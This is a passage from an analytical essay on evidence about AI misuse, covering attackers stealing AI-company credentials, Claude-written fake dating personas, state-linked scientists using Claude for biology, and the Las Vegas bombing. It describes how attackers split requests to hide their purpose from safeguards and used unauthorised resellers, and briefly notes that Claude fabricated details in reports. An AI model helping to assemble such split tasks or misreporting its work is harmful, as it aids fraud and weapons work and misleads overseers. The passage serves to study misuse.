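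Attackers often gained something useful even when they fell short of their goal. One criminal stole access credentials from a company that worked with AI models, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. He said he wanted to use an unreleased Claude model, but failed after trying more than a dozen approaches. He would score zero on a test that measured only whether he reached that goal, even though he had already stolen credentials that he could use or sell.

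Talos and Anthropic seem to disagree about how much skill matters. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored each of the 832 banned accounts for risk. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. But Claude graded people's skill from their prompts, and errors in those grades would make the correlation look weaker than it is. The score also measures how much AI contributed to the risk, while Talos looked at the quality of what people ended up with, and a novice who relies entirely on AI may still end up with a poor tool.

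Fraud needs even less assembly, because when a harm consists of many similar pieces, the attacker can simply add them up. Anthropic describes an app studio whose dating apps used more than 4,700 invented personas to talk to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Claude wrote the personas' messages, other companies' models did other jobs, and real people made the video calls. No single exchange revealed the deception. The messages had to make sense within one conversation, but thousands of conversations didn't have to fit together the way the parts of a weather station must.

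### Scientists with laboratories of their own

Anthropic's report also describes five biology cases involving working scientists. It does not claim that they intended harm, and it omits the names of their institutions. Their research could have led to medical treatments or to something dangerous, and several of the scientists had links to state or military programmes.

The help Claude gave varied widely. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's safeguards had confined the work to its weakest models. The company judged the help to be limited and mainly clerical, along with data analysis and study planning. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete research funding application, including the experimental design, in about an hour. Two more researchers used Claude for computational design, and Anthropic's safeguards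 let most of that work through because they were built to stop novices from making known weapons.

The scientists in these cases already had the training to judge an answer, and at least some had laboratories to test it in, so the cases aren't evidence that a beginner can combine AI answers into a biological weapon. They are more relevant to the argument that experts gain more from AI than novices do, but Anthropic has no measure of how much faster or better the scientists' research became. In one case the research continued after Anthropic's safeguards had blocked the first requests, so it evidently didn't depend on getting those answers from Anthropic, although other companies' models may have supplied them.

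A scientist who asks a model for help may not know the whole goal either. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. In such a programme, the institution combines the researchers' work. Even if a researcher honestly tells the model everything he understands about his purpose, his description will still cover only part of the programme's goal.

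Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic considers its cases evidence that state-linked researchers want to use its models for sensitive work, but explicitly says they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse.

### Did the answers matter in Las Vegas?

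On 1 January 2025 a vehicle exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. The driver, an American special forces soldier, had shot himself just before the blast. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack (Fortune, 2025).

Accounts differ on how important ChatGPT's answers were. Tom's Hardware reported that some were crucial to the planning. According to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information that was already public, along with warnings. A later article in Fortune (2025) agreed that he could have found the information elsewhere, and noted that the public knew roughly what he had asked but not what ChatGPT had answered.

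A reporter for the Las Vegas Review-Journal asked ChatGPT the same 22 questions as the soldier and got detailed answers to 21, but this doesn't show whether the soldier relied on the answers. He had military training and could have used a search engine. The answers may have saved him some time, but the public evidence doesn't establish that he would have failed, or done less damage, without them.

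### What can a case prove?

The break-ins of 2025 and 2026 show that attackers can combine AI models' work into real intrusions, since one confirmed success is enough to prove that it's possible. Recorded cases are much less useful for estimating how often attackers succeed, because investigators see only some of the attempts.

Recorded cases could overstate or understate how often attackers succeed. Suppose 1,000 people try to carry out an attack and 20 succeed, a success rate of 2%. If investigators notice half of the successes, because victims complain, but only 5% of the failures, they will record 10 successes and 49 failures, an apparent success rate of 17%. If successful attackers are better at hiding, so that investigators notice a tenth of the successes and half of the failures, the apparent rate will be 0.4%.

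Each of the main sources covers only a selected part of misuse. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that Talos found its logs because attackers had exposed them by mistake, so careful attackers are probably missing. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and says its published cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. They found that the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, but say better detection may explain part of the increase.

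Companies are also reporting on their own products. An AI developer has a reason to play down the harm its model has done, but a frightening case also makes the model look capable. Anthropic ended its account of the 2025 campaign by arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. Cisco sells security products, so it too gains if customers worry about AI attacks. These incentives don't make the cases false, and Anthropic did disclose Claude's fabrications, which reflect badly on the model. But outsiders can rarely check the details.

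Few cases include any comparison with what the attacker could have done without AI, and sometimes it isn't clear that AI contributed at all. Cisco Talos found one operator secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers, with up to 582 connected at once. He ran AI assistants throughout his servers, but the recovered conversations don't directly link them to the creation of the scheme. He had also discussed using one AI system to direct several others, but Talos found no evidence that he ever got this working.

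A record of many small requests is also weak evidence of deliberate splitting. Programmers have always divided large jobs into small ones, and they often open a new session because the old one got too long. Agents divide up work automatically, and 80% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used Claude Code. In the 2025 campaign, splitting the attack hid its purpose from Claude, but a framework for running many agents at once would have needed to split the work anyway.

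Splitting the work in a way that made it harder and served only to hide its purpose would be better evidence of intent, as would an operator's notes explaining why he split it that way. Anthropic says that the groups developing weapons software split their work to conceal it, but readers cannot verify this. The company had particular trouble with a buyer of military goods for Russian customers, because each of his requests for prices, documents and suppliers looked much like one an honest purchasing manager would send.
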